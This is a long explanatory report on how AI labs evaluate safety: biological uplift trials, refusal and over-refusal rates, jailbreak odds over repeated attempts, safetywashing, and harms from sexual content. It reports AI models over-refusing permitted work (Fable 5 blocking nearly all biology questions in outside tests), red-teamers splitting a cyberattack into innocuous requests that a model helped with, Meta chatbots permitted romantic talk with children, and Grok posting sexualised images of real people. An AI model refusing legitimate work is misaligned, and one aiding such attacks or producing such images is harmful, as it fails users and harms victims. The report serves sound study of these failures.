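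Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric might give an attacker a checklist. Ho and Berg accepted this but thought it could not explain all of the secrecy, because revealing the range of a scale is harmless. The problem extends beyond one company. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard called STREAM, and Gupta and colleagues write that no model report has satisfied that standard. Anthropic's 2026 card is better in that it prints the scales its experts used, but it doesn't give a score at which its conclusion would change. Mowshowitz complained about that omission, though he agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2.

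Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to set the rules in advance. They recruited 527 people for a trial covering all four CBRN domains. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological domains had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. Each participant received a fictional attacker's biography and budget and spent a day writing a plan. One group used the internet, a second used an unreleased model, and a third used the internet on the first day and then revised its plans with the model on the second day. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one.

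Technical and security experts scored each plan between four and six times without knowing who had used the model. To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, and biology was the least concerning. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. Expert-quality answers can still fail to improve a plan much, which is a good reason not to infer uplift from the answers alone.

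Amazon responded to the uplift study by training the model further on the weaknesses found and updating its content filters. When Amazon ran the test again, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest is somewhat weaker evidence than the first test because the developers had aimed their fixes at the problems it measured.

Two of the study's design choices are open to dispute. The researchers applied a strict statistical correction for making many comparisons, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on such corrections here because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The study also assessed reliability separately, by comparing the experts' estimates of a plan's success with the record of past plots. Of 387 known chemical plots, 55% led to the use of an agent, compared with 7% of 42 radiological plots. A plan with a 10% chance of success would therefore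 pass as a radiological plot but fail as a chemical one. This criterion depends on how competent past attackers were, which may be a poor guide to attackers with a capable assistant.

In all such trials, nobody carries out the plans, so the experts have to guess whether they would work. Better statistics cannot remove this limitation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### Laboratory trials with novices

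Researchers can get closer to measuring weapons uplift by having people do harmless laboratory work that uses similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, run by a team mostly from the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

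The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 and a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order, so this is not evidence that models made people worse. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling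 of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to the model group. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a fivefold effect on a typical task very unlikely for those models and users.

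For work done at a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The success rate rose by a factor of about 3.5, and the odds of success (successes over failures) by a factor of 4.16, which is often misquoted as "4.16 times more accurate". In one task, where both groups received the key scientific paper, the group with models scored lower than the group without, 0.534 to 0.582. Models may help novices partly by finding the right document, which doesn't help those who already have it.

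| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 25% | about 63% | 2.53 | about 38 points |
| Computer-based biology tasks (2026) | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 | about 12 points |
| Laboratory, three core tasks (2026) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Laboratory, cell culture only (2026) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |

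The gain in cell culture is about as large in percentage points as the gain on the computer-based tasks, but the ratios are 1.25 and about 3.5. Someone could quote the ratio from the second row to alarm readers or the ratio from the fourth to calm them.

The trial also gives some support to an old objection to text-based tests, that they miss practical skills. Sceptics hold that people learn to keep cultures sterile, or to recognise unhealthy cells, mostly through practice, often alongside someone who already knows how. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to think the models had helped less, while the people without them became more confident that models would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about the tabletop participants' statements that they could not have managed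 alone.

But more than half the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, although the researchers had expected hands-on skill to make it difficult. Ho and Berg had already suspected that sceptics overstated this barrier somewhat. Participants struggled with another core task, joining pieces of DNA, partly because the models gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors of knowledge. Liu and colleagues' agents beat the median expert on three tasks, including designing DNA fragments.

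The laboratory result is the most realistic evidence available, but it will also go out of date the fastest. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. They tested mid-2025 models without specialised biology tools, on people who had four hours of training in how to use the models. Forty per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

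### The rest of the chain, and the people in it

Peppin and colleagues' main objection applies even to a perfect laboratory trial, because an attack is a chain of stages, from intention to release, and a model that helps with some of them may hardly change the chance of completing them all. They called for research on the whole chain, including access to materials, equipment and skilled people. At the time, they knew of no study that connected better information to success at any later stage. Hong and colleagues have since studied part of that connection, but they gave their participants a stocked laboratory, and the tasks did not form one continuous project.

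SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with cyberattack. A model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code entirely on a computer, whereas in biology somebody has to obtain materials and do physical work. OpenAI could therefore test Astra's skill at cyberattack fairly directly, while every biological test uses a substitute for the task it is meant to assess.

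How much the missing stages matter depends on the attacker. Ho and Berg report that virologists consider suitable laboratories expensive and hard to set up unnoticed, but they also report the reply that many people already have access to one. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They mean this as reassurance, but it also suggests that the trials may have the wrong participants. Someone with a laboratory and a degree in a related field has already solved the problems that stop a novice, and might lack only the specialist knowledge that a model can provide.

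Most controlled trials assume the attacker is a beginner working alone. Amazon's researchers excluded experts on the grounds that they could plan an attack anyway, so their existing skill could be mistaken for uplift. This is a fair reason to exclude experts, but many people fall between beginner and expert. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Anthropic similarly found that Mythos 5.1's mistakes tended to go uncorrected when users did not know enough to challenge them. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. Amazon did not allow its participants that much training in the relevant field.

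Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but nobody in their trial had much experience. The best-controlled evidence is therefore about beginners. Anthropic has had the most trouble judging how much its models could help trained people with money. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

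None of these trials measures how many people would attempt an attack. The expected number of extra attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference *D*, and uplift research addresses only *D*.

### Acting on an inconclusive result

The labs' best reply to all this is that they no longer claim to know whether their models have dangerous biological capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes the change. Until about May 2025, the companies said that their models had no such capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have them, and based their case for safety on safeguards instead.

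This lowers the standard a test has to meet. The test only has to be good enough that a low score would be reassuring, so that the lab can take precautions when the score is not low. It does not have to prove that a model would help a terrorist. Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they still judged Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

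The most recent cards follow the same logic. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it treats the model as if it can. It uses automated filters, restricts who can be exempted from them, and guards the model against theft. It concluded that the model falls short on novel weapons, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but still restricted access to some biological research capabilities. Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise build such weapons.

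Those decisions affect what customers can buy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This requirement burdens legitimate scientists, and the company imposes it based on evidence it admits is incomplete.

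But if every strong new model gets the safeguards as a precaution, whatever it scores, the score no longer informs that decision. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections are already in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. It is then more useful to ask whether the safeguards work. In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence on this, that Google DeepMind had published almost none, and that xAI's claims were dubious.

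Labs will face a harder decision at the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz expects a future model to overcome the weaknesses that keep feasibility scores low, and he is not convinced that the present method would detect the change in advance. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that labs keep their thresholds but add warning levels below them, each reached when a model removes a particular obstacle. Labs would then have to say beforehand what they would do at each level, which they now leave to judgement.

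OpenAI tracks biological risk even though the tests for it only loosely meet the company's criterion that a tracked risk be measurable. Google DeepMind's randomised studies of manipulation have much the same design as an uplift trial, so difficulty of measurement is a poor reason for setting a threshold for biological weapons but not for manipulation. The case for treating them differently has to rest on how bad the worst outcome would be in each case.

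## Refusal tests: what a refusal rate does and does not show

As one safeguard, labs now train models to decline dangerous requests, and refusal tests check whether that training works. When critics say that labs measure the wrong things, many of the percentages in dispute come from these tests.

### From a policy to a percentage

A refusal test starts with a written policy on what the model may help with. The lab's staff write prompts that break the policy, run the model on them, and pass the answers to an automated grader, which marks each answer as acceptable or not. The score is the share of acceptable answers. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its "harmless response rate" is the share of prompts for which the model's answer did not help with the requested harm.

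Safe partial answers also pass these tests. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to respond based on whether an answer is safe rather than whether the person asking seems malicious. The models can give a general answer to a question that would be dangerous to answer in detail.

When nearly every answer passes, the grader's mistakes can affect the score as much as the model's. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, a true score of 99.5%. If the grader misses five of the harmful answers and wrongly fails 0.5% of the safe ones, it will report about 95 failures, nearly twice the real number.

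The score also depends on how strict the policy is. Tested without added instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, almost two points below Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, so it counted many such answers as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might give similar advice. A lower score on this test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more people are harmed.

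Labs also revise their tests between releases. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gave the older Fable 5 a harmless response rate of 98.51% in the company's chat app. The September card gave the same model 99.54%, which means its failure rate had fallen by more than two thirds. Anthropic attributes the difference to routine updates to the evaluation. Anyone who compared one model's July figure with another's September figure could mistake the effect of such updates for a difference in safety.

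### Harmful requests and harmless ones

To measure over-refusal, labs use prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but are fine to answer. OpenAI's grader checks whether the model complied with them, and separately checks its other answers for unsafe content. Anthropic reports both rates for the model alone and for the model with the system prompt (standing instructions) that the company uses in its chat app:

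| Model | Harmless responses, model alone | Harmless responses, chat app | Over-refusal, model alone | Over-refusal, chat app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the instructions, every model gave fewer harmful answers and refused more harmless requests. If 100 of every 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, then at Fable 5.1's rates the instructions would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the five answers contain, since preventing five recipes for poison would justify far more needless refusals than preventing five rude jokes.

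The same tension appears between models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refused legitimate requests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, reports that of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

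Better training can improve both rates at once, so a lab cannot justify every needless refusal as necessary for safety. Fable 5 does better than Sonnet 5 in every column of the table. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the company's previous models and also refused fewer harmless ones.

However, Anthropic runs these tests without the additional filters included in the product customers use. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests and send them to an older model. It said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

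That average hid large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in outside tests of its abilities, Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, a testing company, and about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Yet its over-refusal rate in Anthropic's own tests was below 0.6%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had since cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

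Testing without the filters understates how well the product stops misuse, which is a reasonable precaution. But it also understates how often the product blocks harmless requests, so a biologist who read only the over-refusal rate would have had a poor idea of how Fable 5 would respond to a question about viruses.

### What happens after 50 attempts

Most test prompts ask for forbidden help fairly plainly. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are worded to defeat the model's training, and a model that declines nearly every plain request may still comply with some of them. Models also find longer conversations harder. With no added instructions, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to all of Anthropic's single test requests on child safety, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of longer conversations in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim.

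OpenAI tests Astra with a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by other AI models. One of these models wrote half the prompts in each evaluation but none of the training data, which lets OpenAI check whether Astra resists attacks unlike those it trained on. In cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be real, but the choice of prompts explains some of the gap in such comparisons. OpenAI designed the fixed set to defeat its earlier models, so those models were likely to do badly on it.

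The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, compares 54 models from different companies, including three released in November 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, it estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes, and keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

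A small chance per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, an update of GPT-6 Astra, the chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons. The safeguards therefore hold with probability 1 − 0.014 = 0.986 on one attempt. If attempts are independent, they hold on all 50 of 50 attempts with probability 0.986^50, which is about 0.494. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.506,

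or about one half. The same formula gives the other 50-attempt figures here:

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

To keep the chance over 50 attempts down to 5%, a lab would need a rate of about 0.1% per attempt.

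Independence is a strong assumption, because it means every attempt has the same chance of success, whoever makes it and whatever happened before. Suppose instead that 2% of attackers know how to succeed 70% of the time and the rest always fail. The average is still 1.4% per attempt, but after 50 attempts each, only about 2% of attackers would have succeeded.

Gray Swan's competition figures suggest that something like this happens. In one set, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. At that rate, a person who sent 50 independent messages would have about a three in four chance of at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably also varied a great deal.

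The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts and one who succeeds can tell thousands of others. It can overstate the risk too, because a company can notice someone who keeps trying. OpenAI has trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high-risk. The formula therefore cannot give the odds for a real attacker, but it shows why a pass rate of 98.6% is less reassuring than it looks.

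In one of its tests, OpenAI avoids the assumption by measuring repeated attempts directly. An automated attacker holds conversations with the model and adjusts its approach based on the replies. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Getting a model to produce harmful content also does not show that someone could use it to commit a crime. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as such content appears, without establishing whether anyone could use it. Uplift studies try to answer that question. Cybersecurity testers can measure more than whether the model produces harmful content, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model and succeeds only if a program confirms that it achieved a specific goal on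 an isolated system.

### Safetywashing

Safety scores may also not reflect work on safety at all. In 2024, researchers reported that many of these scores rose with models' general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a lab presents an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the warning in January 2026.

A model that knows more will usually make fewer factual errors, so its truthfulness score can rise even if nobody worked on truthfulness. Users benefit from the more accurate answers, but if general ability predicts a safety score almost perfectly across many models, the score gives little information about whether a lab's safety methods work.

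Recent refusal results don't fit this pattern well. Anthropic's newer models are more capable, but several did slightly worse on plainly harmful requests in tests without added instructions. The harmless response rate fell from 97.46% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96.34% for Opus 5, and Anthropic found a slightly lower rate again for Opus 5.5. The rate also fell by more than two percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons tests, attacks succeeded four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. Differences in the two companies' safeguards probably explain more of that gap than differences in the models' general ability.

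Astra's results are harder to interpret because OpenAI made the model more capable and changed its safety training at the same time. Comparing it with the previous model can't separate the effects of the two changes. The Claude and Gray Swan figures cover only a few models. They are evidence that capability doesn't raise refusal scores automatically, but they don't refute the 2024 finding for other kinds of safety benchmark, such as tests of truthfulness.

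### Harm from permitted requests

Even a perfect refusal test would detect only harm that begins with a forbidden request. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort and answer 40,000 claims letters, then dismisses the 30 clerks who used to do that work. None of the insurer's requests breaks a policy. If a lab included them in its tests, they would count as harmless prompts, and the model would lose marks for refusing them.

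A model can also pass a refusal test while giving false answers to innocent questions. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the model wrongly says yes, the test records no over-refusal because the model answered. Catching the mistake requires an accuracy test, which labs run separately. A model that declines fewer questions can also give more wrong answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

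A simple equation shows how much a refusal test leaves out:

*total harm* = (*F* × *r* × *h*) + (*P* × *k*)

Here *F* is the number of forbidden requests that people make, *r* is the share that get a harmful answer, and *h* is the average harm each such answer does. *P* is the number of permitted requests, and *k* is the average harm that follows from each. A refusal test is meant to estimate *r*. It gives no information about *P* × *k*, which stays the same even if a lab reduces *r* to zero. With billions of permitted requests, *P* × *k* could be large even if *k* is tiny. We don't know whether it is, because nobody has measured *k* for most kinds of use. Permitted requests also bring benefits.

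The limitation also applies to deliberate misuse. Testers from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks and reported 11 possible breaches. On review, one was work that Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 was never given the overall aim and each request was acceptable by itself, so a refusal test that judged each request separately would have found nothing wrong. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working attack, always with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable 5.1.

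Labs have begun to test for harmful purposes that emerge gradually. OpenAI evaluates Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence where usually no single message reveals the danger. Anthropic's new evaluation for covert influence campaigns has ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios and counts partial help as a failure. Some of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as fixing code or editing text, and the simulated user reveals the deception little by little.

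These tests cover more than single prompts, but they still depend on a bad purpose showing up somewhere in the conversation. The insurer has no such purpose, and its requests would look the same whether it dismissed the clerks, retrained them or gave them shorter hours.

Other benchmarks test for bad behaviour in ordinary conversations. Gray Swan tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "dark patterns" (manipulative ways of steering them). It sorts its measurements into nine risk areas, which include bias and human–AI interaction but not employment.

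### A check on a safeguard

Defenders of refusal tests can reply that these tests check a safeguard and were never meant to measure harm in society. Brake inspections are useful even though they don't estimate traffic deaths. This is a good answer to anyone who calls refusal tests worthless because they don't measure unemployment.

The reply also limits what labs can claim from the results. A "harmless response rate" of 99.53% describes how a model responded to one set of forbidden requests under one policy, not how much harm the model does. OpenAI's evidence for calling Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" is how the model handled difficult requests. That evidence gives no reason to think that the effects of permitted use are small.

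Refusal tests could cover some neglected harms if labs banned more uses of their models. OpenAI, for example, already bans the use of its tools for political campaigning, so it can count how often a model produces campaign material when asked. This approach would not work for job loss, because a ban on tasks that people are paid to do would rule out most of what businesses buy these models for.

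## Sexual content: three different harms under one label

A refusal test is only as sensible as the policy behind it, and labs' policies on sexual content cover very different cases. An adult may ask a chatbot for an erotic story about invented adults. Someone may ask for sexual material involving a child, or a child may use a chatbot that responds romantically. Someone may upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude version. The complaint that labs worry too much about "sexual content" is much more plausible for the erotic story than for the other cases.

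### Victims, tests and laws

An erotic story about invented adults has no obvious victim when an adult reads it, though the reader might become too attached to the chatbot or a child might find the story. Most democracies let adults view legal pornography and concentrate on keeping it from children. Britain has required platforms to use "highly effective age assurance" for this purpose since July 2025, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case file from Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. Judging by their names, neither of the two sexual categories in OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5 covered ordinary erotica.

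Sexual images of children harm the children whose photographs people alter, and abusers can use such images to blackmail or groom others. Britain and the United States ban realistic images of this kind even if they are computer-generated, while laws on written fiction vary more. Labs test whether their models refuse requests for such material, though Claude Opus 5 did worse on child safety in long conversations than on single requests. Image generators are harder to test because a tester who produces an illegal image may have committed a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed exempting authorised testers.

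A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, can humiliate that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Testing is also difficult here, because uploading a stranger's photograph to see whether a system will undress them would itself violate their consent. The publication Indicator avoided this problem in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) by using a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. Indicator suggested that regulators may need a legally protected way to test with donated photographs of real people.

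### OpenAI's plan for adult erotica

OpenAI's reversal on erotica is a test of the claim that labs restrict it mainly to protect their reputations. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). According to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*, the plan would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video.

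OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). Reputation was one reason. Investors asked why the company would take such a risk for a product with little commercial upside (AI Productivity, *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO*). But the *Financial Times* also reported objections about "unhealthy attachments to AI systems" and the exposure of minors to sexual content (quoted in Thurrott, *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

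Emotional dependence was part of OpenAI's argument for restricting explicit material, although critics list it among the harms that labs neglect because they are preoccupied with such material. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). This suggests that the company did not know whether such chats harm adults, so the critics are right that the restriction rests on thin evidence of harm.

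In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotica and that its adult-content option had no launch date. OpenAI appears not to have launched the option by early December.

The argument about minors depends on how well a company can give teenagers and adults different products. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes this version as having tighter limits on explicit sexual content. If the separation works, there is less reason to restrict what adults can read. But *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised.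 A company that can't reliably protect users it already treats as teenagers has a weak case for offering sexual content to adults.

Lifting a blanket ban on sexual content would probably not free many testers for other work. A lab only has to recognise sexual material to enforce the ban, but if it permits some of that material, it must also tell a 17-year-old from an adult and an invented character from a real person, and check that it can do both when users lie.

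### Health information caught in the filter

Broad filters can also block people who aren't looking for erotica. A teenager asking how to use a condom needs many of the same words as someone asking for pornography, and a crude filter may block both.

One of the most careful measurements predates chatbots. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, imitated teenagers' web searches on 24 health topics and ran six searches for pornography. They then passed the results through seven filtering products at different levels of strictness:

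| Filter setting | Health sites blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

At their strictest setting, the filters blocked four percentage points more pornography than at their loosest, and almost 23 points more health information. Blocking was also above average for some health subjects. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that the researchers found with some terms about sexuality, such as "condoms" and "safe sex".

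Similar filters have shaped what language models learn. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a collection of web text that Google built to train them. Google had discarded every page containing any word on a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. When 100,000 of the discarded pages were grouped by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine and law. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A refusal test wouldn't reveal this kind of loss, because a model can answer a question even if it has learned too little about the subject.

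Image filters make similar mistakes. For a *Guardian* investigation, Mauro and Schellmann (2023) gave commercial image-rating tools a US National Cancer Institute photograph showing a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's tool rated the picture as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence. The journalists chose their pictures by hand, so their results show that the error happens but not how often.

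Companies also disagree about where the limits should be. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how four chatbots handled requests for sexual role-play. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused consistently, GPT-4o tended to redirect the conversation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied up to a point. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and its refusals were sometimes only nominal. The study was small and qualitative, and the developers have since replaced the models. Still, the companies' rules would probably be more alike if they were all responding to the same evidence of injury.

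None of this proves that today's leading models block much health information. Anthropic's recent models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the company's own tests. But that is an average across many subjects, and both the 2002 filters and Claude Fable 5's filters blocked much more in a few areas than they did on average. Anthropic could easily settle the matter by publishing a separate refusal rate for questions about sexual health.

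### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the problem was permissive rules rather than excessive caution. In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz disclosed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. Its rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

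Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and 44 attorneys general wrote to warn AI companies about harm to children. Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

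The case shows that running more refusal tests would not reveal a flaw in the rules used to grade them. An automated grader that followed Meta's rules would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, so a chatbot could have flirted with children and still received a perfect score. To catch such flaws, someone outside the team that wrote the rules has to read them, and Meta had not published its rules.

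The same document let chatbots produce false information as long as they said it was untrue. Meta's rules were therefore lax about both sexual material and falsehoods, which is not what one would expect if strictness about sexual material had been crowding out concern about falsehoods. But one company's rules are weak evidence about the industry.

### Grok's images of real people

The best evidence that some sexual content is a serious present-day harm comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter pictures. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in other people's photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the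 nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Two groups estimated how many of these were sexual. For the *New York Times*, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which implies around three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

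The nonprofit also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The nonprofit's definition of a sexualised image included revealing clothing such as swimwear, so some of the pictures may not have been illegal. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, therefore overstates the finding by describing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material.

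These totals also don't show how many of the people depicted had not consented. *The Guardian* reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin looked at about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. That sample is small, but even if only a tenth of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, Grok would have posted 180,000 such images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

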